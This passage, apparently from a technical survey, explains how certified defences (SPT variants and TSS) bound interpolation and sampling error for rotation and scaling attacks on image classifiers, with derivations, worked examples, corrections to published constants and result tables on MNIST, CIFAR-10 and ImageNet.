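For step 2, suppose a pixel of x′ has value m and p has weight w in the average. The other three pixels have a combined weight of 1 − w, and each could have any value from 0 to 1, so p lies between 1 − (1 − m)/w and m/w. Both limits move outwards as w gets smaller. The program therefore uses the corner of the overlap farthest from p, where w is smallest, and the resulting interval contains the intervals for all other positions in the overlap.

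Fischer and colleagues work through an example with an angle between 23° and 26°. Their pixels are at odd coordinates, two units apart, with the image centre at (0, 0). Positive angles turn the picture the other way from the formulas used earlier. The pixel at (5, 1) in the rotated image takes its value from the point (5 cos γ − sin γ, 5 sin γ + cos γ) in the original. Interval analysis places this point in a box from 4.06 to 4.21 horizontally and from 2.85 to 3.11 vertically. The box is taller than the true vertical range, 2.87 to 3.09, because interval analysis treats the sine and cosine as if they could vary independently.

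To see what this implies for the source pixel (3, 3), note that the box crosses the line y = 3 and so overlaps two cells with this pixel at a corner. In the cell from y = 3 to y = 5, the farthest corner of the overlap is (4.21, 3.11), which gives

w = (5 − 4.21)/2 × (5 − 3.11)/2 ≈ 0.37

Fischer and colleagues' results imply that the rotated pixel has a value of about 0.9, though they do not state it. Even if the other three source pixels were white, they would contribute only 0.63 of that 0.9. The pixel at (3, 3) has to supply the rest, so its value is at least 1 − 0.1/0.37, or 0.73. The upper limit of 2.48 adds no constraint, since no pixel exceeds 1. The other cell gives [0.72, 2.48], so the join is also [0.72, 2.48]. Intersecting it with [0, 1] and the limits from the other rotated pixels leaves [0.73, 1].

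A single observation accounted for nearly all of the narrowing in the original pixel's possible range, because the rotated pixel was bright. At the same weight, any rotated pixel value between 0.37 and 0.63 would have allowed the original pixel to take any value from 0 to 1.

The program can now refine the intervals by repeating the calculation with the neighbours' new limits instead of [0, 1]. For example, if the three neighbours could be no brighter than 0.95, the lower limit for (3, 3) would rise from 0.73 to about 0.81. The farthest corner is no longer always the safe choice, so the program has to check all four corners of each overlap and join the results.

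Fischer and colleagues tested refinement on 20 MNIST images, each rotated by three random angles. The first few rounds lowered the error bound considerably and later rounds lowered it little further, but each extra round took almost no time. They used ten rounds in their main experiments.

### Ruling out angles

As in DistSPT, the program splits Γ into smaller ranges. Here this has a second benefit, because some ranges turn out to be impossible.

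Suppose an attacker shifts a row of pixels to the right by an unknown γ between 0.1 and 0.5 pixels, with black padding, and the system receives (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Each received value is 1 − γ times the original value at that position plus γ times the original value to its left. The last received value is 0, so the fourth and fifth original pixels must both be black. The fourth received value then comes entirely from the third original pixel, so that pixel must equal 0.5/γ. For shifts between 0.1 and 0.4, this would be at least 1.25. Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so the interval of possible values is empty and the program can discard that range of shifts. Only γ = 0.5 gives a valid pixel value, so the original was (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). With 8-bit images, a received 0 could be a rounded value of up to 1/510, so the program would get narrow intervals instead of exact values.

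Fischer and colleagues report that empty intervals are common and speed up the process substantially. The program doesn't have to compute error bounds for a discarded range, however many random angles β it samples. A range that includes 0° is never discarded, because rotating an image by 0° leaves it unchanged.

In the example, the program still has to bound the error for shifts between 0.4 and 0.5. If the defender's random shift is 0.5, shifting the received row again gives exactly (0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25). Shifting the original once by 0.9 to 1 pixel gives a third value between 0 and 0.1 and a fourth between 0.9 and 1. The largest possible distance between the two rows is 0.61, which is also the true error. The bound is tight here partly because the program can compute the twice-shifted row exactly, so only the other row is uncertain.

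The set of possible originals does not depend on β, so the program computes it once per range and reuses it. For real images, the intervals include many images that no rotation in Γ would turn into x′, because they don't capture the connections between pixels. The bound on E remains valid but can be much too high.

### Results on MNIST

Fischer and colleagues attacked 1,000 digits with rotations and 100 with shifts, using the same kind of attack as in their test of BaseSPT, then ran IndivSPT on the attacked images.

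| | Rotations within ±10° | Shifts within ±1 pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 82% | 75% |
| Certified to match the original | 81% | 59% |
| Time for the error analysis | 0.26 s | 14.14 s |
| Time for smoothing | 25.03 s | 19.89 s |

For rotations, E was 0.45 and the pixel noise 0.3, so the inner majority had to be at least 93.3%. The outer vote used 200 random angles with a standard deviation of 30°, and another 500 angles were used to determine ρ_E. Even if none of the 500 gives an error above E, ρ_E is about 1.4%. About three quarters of the outer votes are then enough to certify rotations of up to ±10°.

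The first two rows measure different things, since a certified digit can be misclassified both before and after the attack. Fischer and colleagues do not report what share of digits were both correct and certified, but for rotations it must be at least 63%. In the NeurIPS version, 98% of rotated digits were classified correctly and 76% of those were certified, but these figures predate the bug fix and were obtained with other settings.

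As in the DistSPT test of shifts, the certified radius does not cover the attacker's whole square. Fischer and colleagues count a digit as certified if its radius is at least 1 pixel, but a circle of that radius misses the square's corners, which make up about 21% of its area. The share of digits certified against every allowed shift may therefore be lower than 59%.

The error analysis took over 50 times as long for shifts as for rotations because the program could rule out fewer possible originals. A shift also has two parameters, and splitting each into ten ranges gives 100 combinations. Five parameters would give 100,000. A reviewer of the paper by Fischer and colleagues doubted that the inverse could be computed efficiently for transformations with many parameters.

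### Why the method fails on large photographs

On ImageNet, the estimates of E are around 40, but Fischer and colleagues consider only values up to 2 manageable. With their ImageNet sample sizes, even a unanimous inner vote certifies an error of only about 2.7 times the standard deviation of the noise. An E of 40 would therefore need a standard deviation of about 15, when pixel values range from 0 to 1.

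The computed limits still look like the original photograph. Fischer and colleagues describe the refined result as perfectly recognisable to a person, but they also observe a pattern of artefacts where the program could not narrow the pixel values enough. E can be huge even when the image is recognisable, because an error of 40 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image is only about 0.1 per value.

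Judging by the arithmetic, there are two likely reasons. Photographs contain many mid-tones, which constrain the original much less than the black and white of a handwritten digit. Larger images also need much narrower ranges of angles. A range of 2° moves the source point of a pixel at the edge by about half a pixel in a 28-pixel digit, but by nearly nine pixels in a 512-pixel photograph. Once the box extends beyond the four cells around a source pixel, the smallest possible weight is zero and the observation gives no limit.

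The method also requires knowing which interpolation the attacker used. If the attacker used bicubic interpolation, the true original might lie outside a set computed for bilinear interpolation, and the certificate would be invalid. Fischer and colleagues say that the inverse can generally be adapted to other kernels, but they did not adapt it.

### Using DistSPT on received images

The last section described DistSPT as starting from the unrotated image, but the version that tests E on a sample can also start from x′, because its E covers most originals from the distribution and the argument from the votes at x′ applies unchanged. In a separate test, Fischer and colleagues rotated 100 MNIST digits adversarially within ±30°. For 91 of them, DistSPT gave the correct label and certified that the original gets the same label.

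That is a better result than IndivSPT achieved over a third of the range, and it requires no error analysis when the image arrives. But the guarantee is weaker, because E is invalid for up to 1% of originals and the system can't identify them. It also assumes that the attacker chooses only the angle. An attacker who also chooses the picture could pick one with unusually fine detail, for which E does not hold. IndivSPT's guarantee does not depend on where the original came from.

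## Bounding the error between sampled angles or scales with a Lipschitz constant

The SPT methods have to bound the composition error, while TSS has to bound the sampling error, which is the largest distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest sampled one. Li and colleagues compute this bound for both rotation and scaling with a procedure they call TSS-DR, where DR stands for differentially resolvable.

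### A coarse grid for the classifier, a fine grid for distances

Suppose the attacker can choose any parameter from a to b. TSS-DR spaces N first-level parameters α₁, …, α_N evenly over this range, including both ends. The smoothed classifier has to return c_A at each of them. Between each pair of neighbours α_i and α_{i+1}, TSS-DR then places n evenly spaced second-level parameters γ₁, …, γ_n, again including both ends. The program computes the images at these second-level parameters and measures how far each one is from the images at α_i and α_{i+1}, without running the classifier on them.

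In *Provable Robust Learning Based on Transformation-Specific Smoothing*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2020) used 556 first-level angles for rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, with up to 2,000 second-level angles in each gap between them. The first-level angles are 0.036° apart, and the second-level angles are about 0.00002° apart.

With φ(x, α) again standing for the transformed image, write

g_i(α) = ‖φ(x, α) − φ(x, α_i)‖₂²

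for its squared distance from sample i. If α lies in the gap between α_i and α_{i+1}, the nearer of the two samples is at squared distance min{g_i(α), g_{i+1}(α)}. The program looks for a number M_i that this quantity never exceeds anywhere in the gap. If M is the largest of these numbers, √M is at least as large as the sampling error M_S. By Corollary 2, the certificate then holds if √M < R, where R is the smallest certified radius at any first-level sample.

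### From two known values to everything in between

Even 2,000 distances per gap leave infinitely many angles unchecked, but a Lipschitz constant makes it possible to bound the error at those angles too. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if |g(s) − g(t)| ≤ L|s − t| for all s and t, which means that g changes by at most L per unit of its input.

Suppose that g(0) = 3, g(2) = 5 and L = 4. Starting from the left end, g(t) can be at most 3 + 4t. Starting from the right end, it can be at most 5 + 4(2 − t). Both limits apply, so g(t) can't exceed their average, which is 8 whatever the value of t. In general, on an interval of length h with known values g(c) and g(d) at its ends,

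g(t) ≤ (g(c) + g(d))/2 + Lh/2

TSS-DR applies this argument to g_i and g_{i+1} on every second-level interval and keeps the smaller of the two bounds, since an image only has to be close to one sample. The published formula is

M_i = ½ · max over j of min{g_i(γ_j) + g_i(γ_{j+1}), g_{i+1}(γ_j) + g_{i+1}(γ_{j+1})} + L(b − a)/((N − 1)(n − 1))

The fraction (b − a)/((N − 1)(n − 1)) is the length of one second-level interval. The formula therefore adds L times this length, which is twice what the derivation requires. The extra margin matters because the published values of L are too small.

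The second grid saves much computation. To get an equally small Lipschitz term from a single grid, the certifier would need a first-level angle at each of the roughly 1.1 million second-level positions in the CIFAR-10 example. With up to 10,000 noisy copies per angle, that could require 11 billion runs of the base classifier for one small image, compared with at most 5.6 million for 556 angles. Rotating an image and computing two distances takes far less work than running a 110-layer network, the kind Li and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, thousands of times.

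### The constant for rotation

L must bound how fast the squared distance between two images can change with the angle. The derivation first bounds how fast a source point moves, then how fast one pixel's value changes, then its squared difference, and finally the sum over all pixels.

As the rotation angle changes, the point from which a pixel takes its value moves along a circle. If the pixel is d pixels from the centre of the image, the circle has radius d and the point moves at d pixels per radian.

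**Change in the pixel's value.** While the source point stays between the same four pixels, bilinear interpolation gives a value that changes smoothly. Moving the point one pixel horizontally or vertically changes the value by at most m_Δ, the difference between the brightest and darkest of the four. The point's horizontal and vertical speeds add up to at most √2 times its actual speed, so the pixel's value changes by at most √2 · d · m_Δ per radian. The value doesn't jump when the point crosses into another square of four pixels, so the bound holds along the whole path if m_Δ is the largest among all the squares the point visits.

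For example, if a pixel is 10 pixels from the centre and m_Δ is 0.5, a rotation by 0.1° moves its source point by 0.017 pixels and changes its value by at most 0.012.

**Change in the squared difference.** Let p₀ be the pixel's value in the first-level image, and p and q its values at two other angles in the gap. Then

(p − p₀)² − (q − p₀)² = (p − q)(p + q − 2p₀)

All three values lie between 0 and m̄, the brightest value among the pixels that the source point passes between. The second factor is therefore at most 2m̄ in absolute value, and the squared difference changes by at most 2√2 · d · m_Δ · m̄ per radian.

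Adding this up over the pixels inside the disc mask and over the colour channels gives

L = 2√2 · Σ d · m_Δ · m̄

The program evaluates this sum separately for each gap, because the source points pass different pixels in each, and takes the largest result. Lemma 4 of Li and colleagues has the same form but with 2 in place of 2√2:

L_r = max over i of Σ 2d · m_Δ · m̄

The disc mask is essential here, because it removes the pixels that padding would make jump to black.

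The angles must be in radians to match L from Lemma 4, although Li and colleagues define rotation in degrees. A source point moves d pixels per radian, but only about d/57 per degree. The range from −10° to 10° is therefore 0.349 in the formula for M_i. Entering 20 instead makes the added term 57 times too large, which gives a valid but practically useless bound. Converting L to a rate per degree while leaving the range in radians is more dangerous, because the term is then 57 times too small and the bound may be invalid.

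### Scaling, and pixels that jump to black

For scaling, the parameter is the scale factor itself, with no need for logarithms because TSS never scales an image twice. The source point of a pixel at distance d from the centre lies at distance d/α from it, so it moves at a speed of d/α². This is fastest for the smallest factor in the range, a. The remaining steps are the same as for rotation and give

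L = 2√2 · Σ d · m_Δ · m̄ / a²

Lemma 5 of Li and colleagues has √2 instead of 2√2, and its sum includes every pixel in the image because they don't apply a disc mask for scaling.

Source points move faster at small scales. With a = 0.7, the source point of a pixel 100 pixels from the centre moves by 0.2 pixels when the scale factor changes by 0.001. At a factor of 1.3, it moves less than a third as far. Replacing a with α_i, the lower end of each gap, is valid and gives smaller constants at larger scales.

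With black padding, a pixel's value can jump when its source point leaves the original image, and no Lipschitz constant can bound that jump. But the jumps occur at known scale factors. The pixels in column r turn black when the factor drops below |r − c_W|/c_W, and those in row s when it drops below |s − c_H|/c_H, so an image with W columns and H rows has at most H + W jumps.

There are usually far fewer jumps than the limit, because columns at equal distances from the centre jump at the same factor, and in a square image so do the corresponding rows. For factors from 0.7 to 1.3, a 32 × 32 image has 5 jumps and a 224 × 224 image has 34, compared with limits of 64 and 448. All the jumps occur at factors of 1 or less. On the larger image they are about 0.009 apart, so about 70 first-level factors are enough to ensure that no two neighbouring factors have more than one jump between them.

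If a gap contains a jump at t, the program has to split it there. An image on one side of t can differ greatly from the sample on the other side, so each part of the gap needs the sample on its own side:

M_i = the larger of max g_i(α) for α_i ≤ α < t, and max g_{i+1}(α) for t ≤ α ≤ α_{i+1}

The same Lipschitz argument bounds each part. At the jump, the bound can use only the second-level value on the same side plus L times the distance to t. Gaps with a jump have a larger sampling error than others, because an image just before the jump may be almost a whole first-level step from its sample, compared with at most half a step in other gaps.

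The version that Li and colleagues print swaps the two samples, so it compares each image with the sample beyond the jump. This is still a valid upper bound, since the distance to the nearer sample can't exceed the distance to either one, but it includes the full size of the jump. On a white 224 × 224 colour image, the outermost ring of pixels turns black when the scaling factor drops just below 1, a jump of about 52 in ℓ2 distance. With σ = 0.5, the noise level Li and colleagues use on ImageNet, R can't exceed about 1.5, so hardly any photograph could pass with the formula as printed. But they certify a quarter of ImageNet photographs against scaling, so their program presumably uses the nearer sample.

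The mask for scaling described earlier removes the jumps altogether.

### Checking the published constants

The constants in Lemmas 4 and 5 are both smaller than the ones derived above because of two slips in the appendix of Li and colleagues.

The first slip is in the proof for rotation, which gives the speed of the source point as √2 · d. The correct speed is d, because the squares of the sine and cosine add up to 1. This makes the constant larger than necessary. The second slip affects both lemmas. The factor 2 from the squared difference appears in one line of the proof but is missing from the final result. The constant in Lemma 4 is therefore too small by a factor of √2, and the constant in Lemma 5 by a factor of 2.

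The formula for M_i compensates for this by adding L times the full length of a second-level interval instead of half the length. In the table, S is the sum of d · m_Δ · m̄, and h is the length of a second-level interval.

| | Rotation | Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Constant from the derivation | 2√2 · S | 2√2 · S/a² |
| Constant in the printed lemma | 2 · S | √2 · S/a² |
| Term needed (derived constant, half an interval) | √2 · S · h | √2 · S · h/a² |
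| Term added (printed constant, whole interval) | 2 · S · h | √2 · S · h/a² |

The published procedure adds 41% more than necessary for rotation and exactly the necessary amount for scaling. The appendix's pseudocode for rotation also uses the whole interval, so a program that follows it computes a valid bound.

In the proof for scaling, the appendix gives a formula for M that adds only half an interval, which is safe only with the derived constants. Combined with the printed Lemma 5, it supplies only half of the term that the proof requires. A programmer makes the same mistake by noticing that the main formula adds twice as much as the Lipschitz argument requires and correcting that without also switching to the derived constants.

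For rotation on a fine first-level grid, the printed constant is large enough without this compensation. The derivation allowed p to differ from p₀ by as much as m̄, but a pixel can't change that much during a very small rotation. If H is the first-level step in radians, the difference is at most √2 · d · m_Δ · H. Lemma 4 holds as printed as long as no source point moves more than half a pixel between neighbouring first-level angles. In the CIFAR-10 example with 556 angles, every source point moves less than a hundredth of a pixel.

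### A worked example

The 5 × 5 image with one white pixel directly beside the centre, at (3, 2), is small enough to show the whole calculation. The attacker can rotate it by any angle from 0° to 10°, and the certifier's first-level samples are only the two endpoints, so N = 2. The disc mask keeps the nine pixels nearest the centre.

The two brightest pixels account for nearly all of the distance between the images:

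| Angle | Value at (3, 2) | Value at (3, 3) | Squared distance from 0° | Squared distance from 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0599 |
| 5° | 0.909 | 0.083 | 0.0152 | 0.0148 |
| 10° | 0.814 | 0.159 | 0.0599 | 0 |

The squared distance from the nearer sample peaks at about 0.0150, just below 5°. Its square root is the sampling error of 0.12 found earlier.

To find L, the program looks for pixels whose source points touch a square of four pixels that includes the white one. It finds five, three at distance 1 from the centre and two at distance √2. Both m_Δ and m̄ are 1 for all five, so Lemma 4 gives L = 2 × (3 + 2√2), or about 11.7. The range of 10° is 0.1745 radians, so the added term is 2.03/(n − 1).

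| n | Second-level step | Added term | √M | Vote needed at both samples, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.5° | 0.102 | 0.34 | 91% |
| 201 | 0.05° | 0.0102 | 0.16 | 74% |
| 2,001 | 0.005° | 0.0010 | 0.13 | 69% |

Suppose that the votes for c_A have lower bounds of 80% at 0° and 76% at 10°. The smaller bound determines the radius, so R = 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.76), or about 0.18. With 201 second-level angles, √M is 0.16 and the certificate holds for every angle from 0° to 10°. With 21 second-level angles, the certificate fails, although the images, classifier and votes are the same. A failed test with a small n may therefore be due more to a loose bound than to the classifier, and the remedy is to increase n before running the classifier on more angles.

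The bound needs so many second-level angles because L is a considerable overestimate. At 5°, the squared distance from the 0° image grows by about 0.35 per radian, while L allows 11.7. Most of the excess comes from m̄, which is 1, whereas the pixel at (3, 2) has changed by only 0.09.

### Stopping early when running the classifier

Once √M is known, the certifier has to show that the certified radius at every first-level sample exceeds it. The exact radius doesn't matter. Li and colleagues use this to save classifier runs, in a procedure they call progressive sampling:

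1. Transform x with the next first-level parameter α_i.
2. Label a batch of noisy copies (256 on CIFAR-10) and add the results to the count for this sample.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p_A from all its copies so far, and from it the radius R_i = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).
4. If R_i > √M, move on to the next parameter. If not, label another batch, up to a limit of 10,000 copies.
5. If the limit is reached without success, reject the image and skip all the remaining parameters.

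The image gets a certificate if every first-level sample passes. In these experiments c_A is the image's true class, so the program doesn't need a separate batch to guess it. The N samples share the permitted failure rate, which must also account for the repeated tests in step 4, because each new batch is another chance to pass by luck.

The same procedure covers combined attacks if the program replaces √M with a larger threshold. Earlier, brightness changes of up to b₀, smoothed with standard deviation σ_b, raised the threshold for R. If the attacker also adds any pixel perturbation of ℓ2 length up to r, the threshold becomes

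√((√M + r)² + σ²b₀²/σ_b²)

The perturbation adds directly to √M because, in the worst case, it points in the same direction as the difference between the rotated image and its nearest sample.

The number of noisy copies a sample needs depends strongly on this threshold. On CIFAR-10, with rotations up to 10°, brightness changes up to 0.1, σ = 0.05 and σ_b = 0.2, a √M of 0.05 requires a vote of about 87%. If all the copies agree, one batch of 256 is enough. Adding a perturbation with r = 0.05 raises the required vote to 98%, and a sample then needs three batches even if all its copies agree. The average time per image rose from 62 to 133 seconds.

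The time needed to reject an image depends on how early a sampled angle fails. An angle that fails always uses the full 10,000 copies, but the program then stops, so an image that fails at the first angle takes very little computation overall. The pseudocode starts at one end of the range, which is a good choice if, as Li and colleagues suspect, harmful angles are more common near the ends.

Some images can also be rejected without running the classifier. With 10,000 copies and 556 angles, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3σ, so certification fails for any classifier if √M is larger than that.

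### What the bound costs

Computing M takes about N × n transformations of the image, each with two distance calculations. For N = 556 and n = 200, that is about 111,000 rotations. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues did the whole computation in just under 2 seconds per image with 10 parallel processes, and scaling was faster. For speed, they wrote their own rotation and scaling routines in C, which ran three to five times as fast as those in OpenCV, a widely used image library. They also replaced Python loops with array operations, which sped up the calculation of L by a factor of 20 to 40.

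M depends on the image, the range of angles or scales, the mask, the resolution and the interpolation method, but not on the classifier or the noise level. A certifier can therefore compute it once for each test image and reuse it for every network, unless the range, mask, resolution or interpolation method changes.

Larger images take more computation because each transformation takes longer and L is larger. The sum of the distances d over the pixels in the disc is roughly proportional to the cube of the image's width, so it is about 370 times as large for a 224 × 224 image as for a 32 × 32 one. Neighbouring pixels tend to be more alike at higher resolution, which makes m_Δ smaller and offsets part of this increase.

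### How many samples to use

Li and colleagues tested different values of N and n on CIFAR-10, with rotations up to 10° and brightness changes up to 10%. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three noise levels.

| N | n | Average √M | Time for M | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.09 | σ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 2,000 | 0.050 | 22.5 s | 70.2% | 65.2% | 61.2% |
| 556 | 200 | 0.131 | 2.0 s | 42.0% | 59.2% | 60.4% |
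| 56 | 2,000 | 0.322 | 1.9 s | 1.2% | 12.6% | 29.2% |
| 56 | 200 | 0.499 | 0.3 s | 0.0% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The best result for this attack, the 70.2% that Li and colleagues report as their main figure, required n = 2,000 and took 22.5 seconds rather than 2. With n = 200, the best certified accuracy was 60.4%, and it required more noise, which also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 83.0% to 79.6%.

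Spending more time computing M can reduce the total time. At σ = 0.05, increasing n from 200 to 2,000 added about 20 seconds for the bound, but the average certification time fell from 490 to 62 seconds. The smaller √M lowered the required vote from 99.6% to 87%. Even when every noisy copy agrees, establishing a vote of 99.6% takes 14 batches per angle, compared with one for 87%.

The second and third rows of the table involve almost the same number of rotations and took almost the same time, but √M is about two and a half times as large with 56 first-level angles as with 556. No amount of second-level sampling can make up for a coarse first level, because the images are far from their nearest first-level samples. The formula for M_i fits the four averages well if the measured distances alone would give a √M of about 0.03 with N = 556 and about 0.30 with N = 56. The Lipschitz term then accounts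 for roughly 95% of M in the second row and 65% in the first. With 556 angles and no second-level angles between them, √M would be about 1.8, more than ten times the largest radius that a classifier with σ = 0.05 could certify.

The results on MNIST, for scaling by up to 50% with brightness changes of up to 50%, follow the same pattern.

| N | n | Average √M | Time for M | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.09 | σ = 0.12 |
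|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 500 | 0.064 | 10.5 s | 97.2% | 97.4% | 96.6% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 0.163 | 0.9 s | 18.8% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| 250 | 500 | 0.441 | 0.7 s | 0.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| 250 | 50 | 0.641 | 0.1 s | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Here a bound that takes little compute does little harm if the noise level is high enough. Handwritten digits remain legible with more noise, so at σ = 0.09 the certifier could use n = 50 and lose less than half a percentage point. But certification then took 218 seconds on average instead of 76, so this saved no time overall for a single network.

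Since the Lipschitz term dominates M in the CIFAR-10 setting that takes 2 seconds, a smaller L would help more than a faster computer. The limit on how much a pixel can change between neighbouring first-level angles provides one for rotation. Using √2 · d · m_Δ · H in place of m̄ in the derivation gives

L = 4H · Σ d² · m_Δ²

where H is again the first-level step in radians. With this constant, half a second-level interval is enough. For 556 angles on CIFAR-10, the added term becomes more than a hundred times smaller than the published one. By the same fit, √M at n = 200 would fall from 0.131 to about 0.03, which is lower than the published method achieved with ten times as many rotations.

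## Choosing a method: accuracy, strength of guarantee and cost

TSS can shrink its error bound by sampling more angles, while DistSPT can't, and the published accuracies reflect this. In 2021 Li and colleagues compared TSS with several earlier methods, including DistSPT, DeepG, plain interval analysis and Semantify-NN, which puts a transformation layer in front of the network and verifies the two together. The table gives certified accuracy, with a dash where there is no figure.

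| Attack | TSS | DistSPT | DeepG | Semantify-NN | Interval analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±50°, MNIST | 97.4% | 82% | at most 85.8% | at most 92.5% | at most 6.0% |
| Rotation ±10°, CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 37% | 62.5% | – | 20.2% |
| Rotation ±30°, CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 22% | 10.6% | at most 49.4% | 0.0% |
| Rotation ±30°, ImageNet | 30.4% | 16%, random attacks only | – | – | – |
| Scaling ±30%, MNIST | 97.2% | – | 85.0% | – | 16.4% |
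| Scaling ±30%, CIFAR-10 | 58.8% | – | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |
| Scaling ±30%, ImageNet | 26.4% | – | – | – | – |

The DistSPT figures are from Fischer and colleagues and are for the version that tests E on each image. One appendix table in the TSS paper lists 99.0% for MNIST scaling, but all the others list 97.2%.

TSS has the highest figure in every row. However, the table compares complete systems, each with its own networks and training, so it doesn't show how much of the lead comes from how TSS handles interpolation.

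### Why the rows are not fully comparable

Several entries are only upper limits. Li and colleagues ran DeepG and interval analysis on MNIST at ±30°. A method can't certify more images over ±50° than over ±30°, so these results are upper limits for ±50°. The code for Semantify-NN was not public, so they worked from its reported average certified angle of 46.24° on MNIST. With that average, at most 46.24/50 of the images, or 92.5%, can have a certified angle of 50° or more. The true share is probably well below this limit, because reaching it would require every image to have a certified angle of either exactly 50° or zero.

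The DeepG figure for MNIST is also uncertain. Li and colleagues ran DeepG for roughly 1,000 seconds per image and got 85.8%. Fischer and colleagues quote 87% at 35 seconds per image from DeepG's own paper, and 97% with further refinement. These results are hard to reconcile, since 1,000 seconds should have allowed plenty of refinement. If 97% is right, the main advantage of TSS over DeepG for rotated digits is its wider range of angles.

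At small rotations, most of TSS's lead over DeepG seems to come from a more accurate network. Li and colleagues used DeepG with the networks that came with its code, while TSS used a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. In the earlier test by Fischer and colleagues, DeepG's CIFAR-10 network labelled 74 of 100 images correctly, and DeepG verified 65 of those, or 88%. Verifying 65% of all the images is close enough to 62.5% to suggest that the test used the same ±10° range. The TSS network labels 83.2% of unrotated images correctly, and TSS certifies 85% of those at ±10°. At ±30°, DeepG verifies 10.6% and TSS certifies 63.6%, a gap that network accuracy can't explain.

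The number of sampled angles limits DistSPT's certified accuracy. Its CIFAR-10 results use 50 random angles per image. On ImageNet, Fischer and colleagues raised the number from 50 to 200 and reduced the pixel noise from 0.5 to 0.4, and certified accuracy at 30° rose from 11% to 16%. Sampling more angles would probably add a few percentage points on CIFAR-10 too, but not the 30 or 40 by which DistSPT trails TSS.

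The guarantees differ in strength. DeepG's proofs are deterministic, while TSS certificates have a failure rate of 0.1% and DistSPT certificates have a failure rate of 1%. DistSPT's ImageNet figure holds only against random attacks, and it applies to larger images than the TSS figure.

The test sets are also small. Li and colleagues used 500 images per data set, so the 95% confidence interval for the 30.4% result on ImageNet runs from about 26% to 35%. Differences of one or two points between separate tests of this size could easily be due to chance.

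### Why TSS needs less noise on small images

Both methods use pixel noise to account for interpolation error, and a larger error requires more noise or a larger majority. On CIFAR-10 at ±10°, DistSPT has an average error E of 0.34 and uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.18. Its inner classifier therefore needs a majority of about 97% on a rotated copy for that copy to count.

TSS uses noise of 0.05 for the same range. With its finest sampling, √M averages 0.05, so a majority of 84% is enough. The noise is less than a third as strong and the required majority is lower, although that majority must hold at every sampled angle. The network also keeps more of its ordinary accuracy when there is less noise.

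Computing √M doesn't require a classifier, so anyone using TSS can compute it first and then choose the noise level σ for training. Every sampled angle needs a majority of about 84% if σ equals √M, and about 98% if σ is half of √M.

Li and colleagues did not tune σ, and on CIFAR-10 their main setting for scaling was not the best one.

| Noise level σ, CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±30°: certified | Rotation: unaltered images | Scaling ±30%: certified | Scaling: unaltered images |
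|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 63.6% | 82.0% | 59.0% | 85.4% |
| 0.09 | 62.0% | 78.6% | 59.4% | 81.6% |
| 0.12 | 59.0% | 72.2% | 58.8% | 79.2% |

The main comparison used a noise level of σ = 0.12 for scaling. With σ = 0.05, just as many images would have been certified, and accuracy on unaltered images would have been 6 percentage points higher. On MNIST, the choice of σ hardly matters, because certified accuracy stays between 96% and 98% for σ from 0.05 to 0.20.

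### The price on ImageNet

Photographs need far more noise, and the loss of accuracy is large. The undefended network labels 74.4% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly.

| Noise level σ, ImageNet | Rotation ±30°: certified | Rotation: unaltered images | Scaling ±30%: certified | Scaling: unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8% | 55.6% | 7.2% | 58.8% |
| 0.50 | 30.4% | 46.2% | 26.4% | 50.8% |
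| 1.00 | 20.0% | 32.2% | 17.4% | 33.8% |

Certified accuracy is highest at the middle noise level, σ = 0.50, where 66% of correctly labeled photographs get a certificate for rotation. At σ = 0.25, the network labels more photographs correctly, but only 18% of those get a certificate. At σ = 1.00, the share is 62%, and the network labels fewer photographs correctly than at σ = 0.50.

If √M were 0.5 for a typical photograph, the majority needed at every sampled angle would be 98% at σ = 0.25, 84% at σ = 0.50 and 69% at σ = 1.00. Raising σ from 0.50 to 1.00 lowers the required majority, but the network then sees so much noise that its votes become less decisive.

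Sampling more densely takes more computing time but might avoid this trade-off. It helped on CIFAR-10 and might also help with photographs at σ = 0.25, where at most 55.6% could be certified, but Li and colleagues report no such experiment.

It is also worth asking what the certificate protects against. Li and colleagues attacked both the undefended network and the TSS classifier in three ways:

- One attack tries up to 100 parameters drawn evenly from the range.
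- Another draws them mostly from near the two ends of the range.
- The last starts from such a draw and moves the parameter in steps of a tenth of the range, ten times, each time in the direction that raises the network's loss more.

An attack succeeds if any of its attempts produces a wrong label. The table gives the lowest accuracy that any of the three attacks produced.

| Attack on ImageNet | Undefended, attacked | TSS, attacked | TSS, certified |
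|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±30° | 37.0% | 37.8% | 30.4% |
| with brightness ±20% | 21.2% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| with brightness and ℓ2 noise of 0.05 | 14.0% | 36.4% | 26.6% |
| Scaling ±30% | 49.8% | 36.4% | 26.4% |
| with brightness ±30% | 8.8% | 36.0% | 23.4% |
| with brightness and ℓ2 noise of 0.05 | 4.8% | 35.6% | 22.6% |

Against rotation alone, the undefended network does about as well as the TSS classifier. Against scaling alone, it does 13 points better. Li and colleagues explain that a single rotation or scaling is too weak an attack to outweigh the accuracy lost to certification. In the earlier test by Fischer and colleagues, an undefended ImageNet network still scored 56% under random rotations in the same range, so the comparison also depends on how the attack and the images are set up.

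The TSS classifier's true accuracy against the worst rotation lies between 30.4% and 37.8%, apart from the small failure rate. The undefended network has an upper limit of 37.0% but no lower limit, so a better search could reduce that figure by an unknown amount.

The case for TSS is stronger when the attacker can do more than rotate or rescale the image. If the attacker can also change brightness, the undefended network's accuracy under attack falls below the accuracy TSS certifies. On the smaller data sets, this happens with rotation or scaling alone. On CIFAR-10, TSS certifies 63.6% accuracy for rotations up to 30°, while attacks reduce the undefended network to 21.4%. For scaling, the figures are 58.8% and 51.2%.

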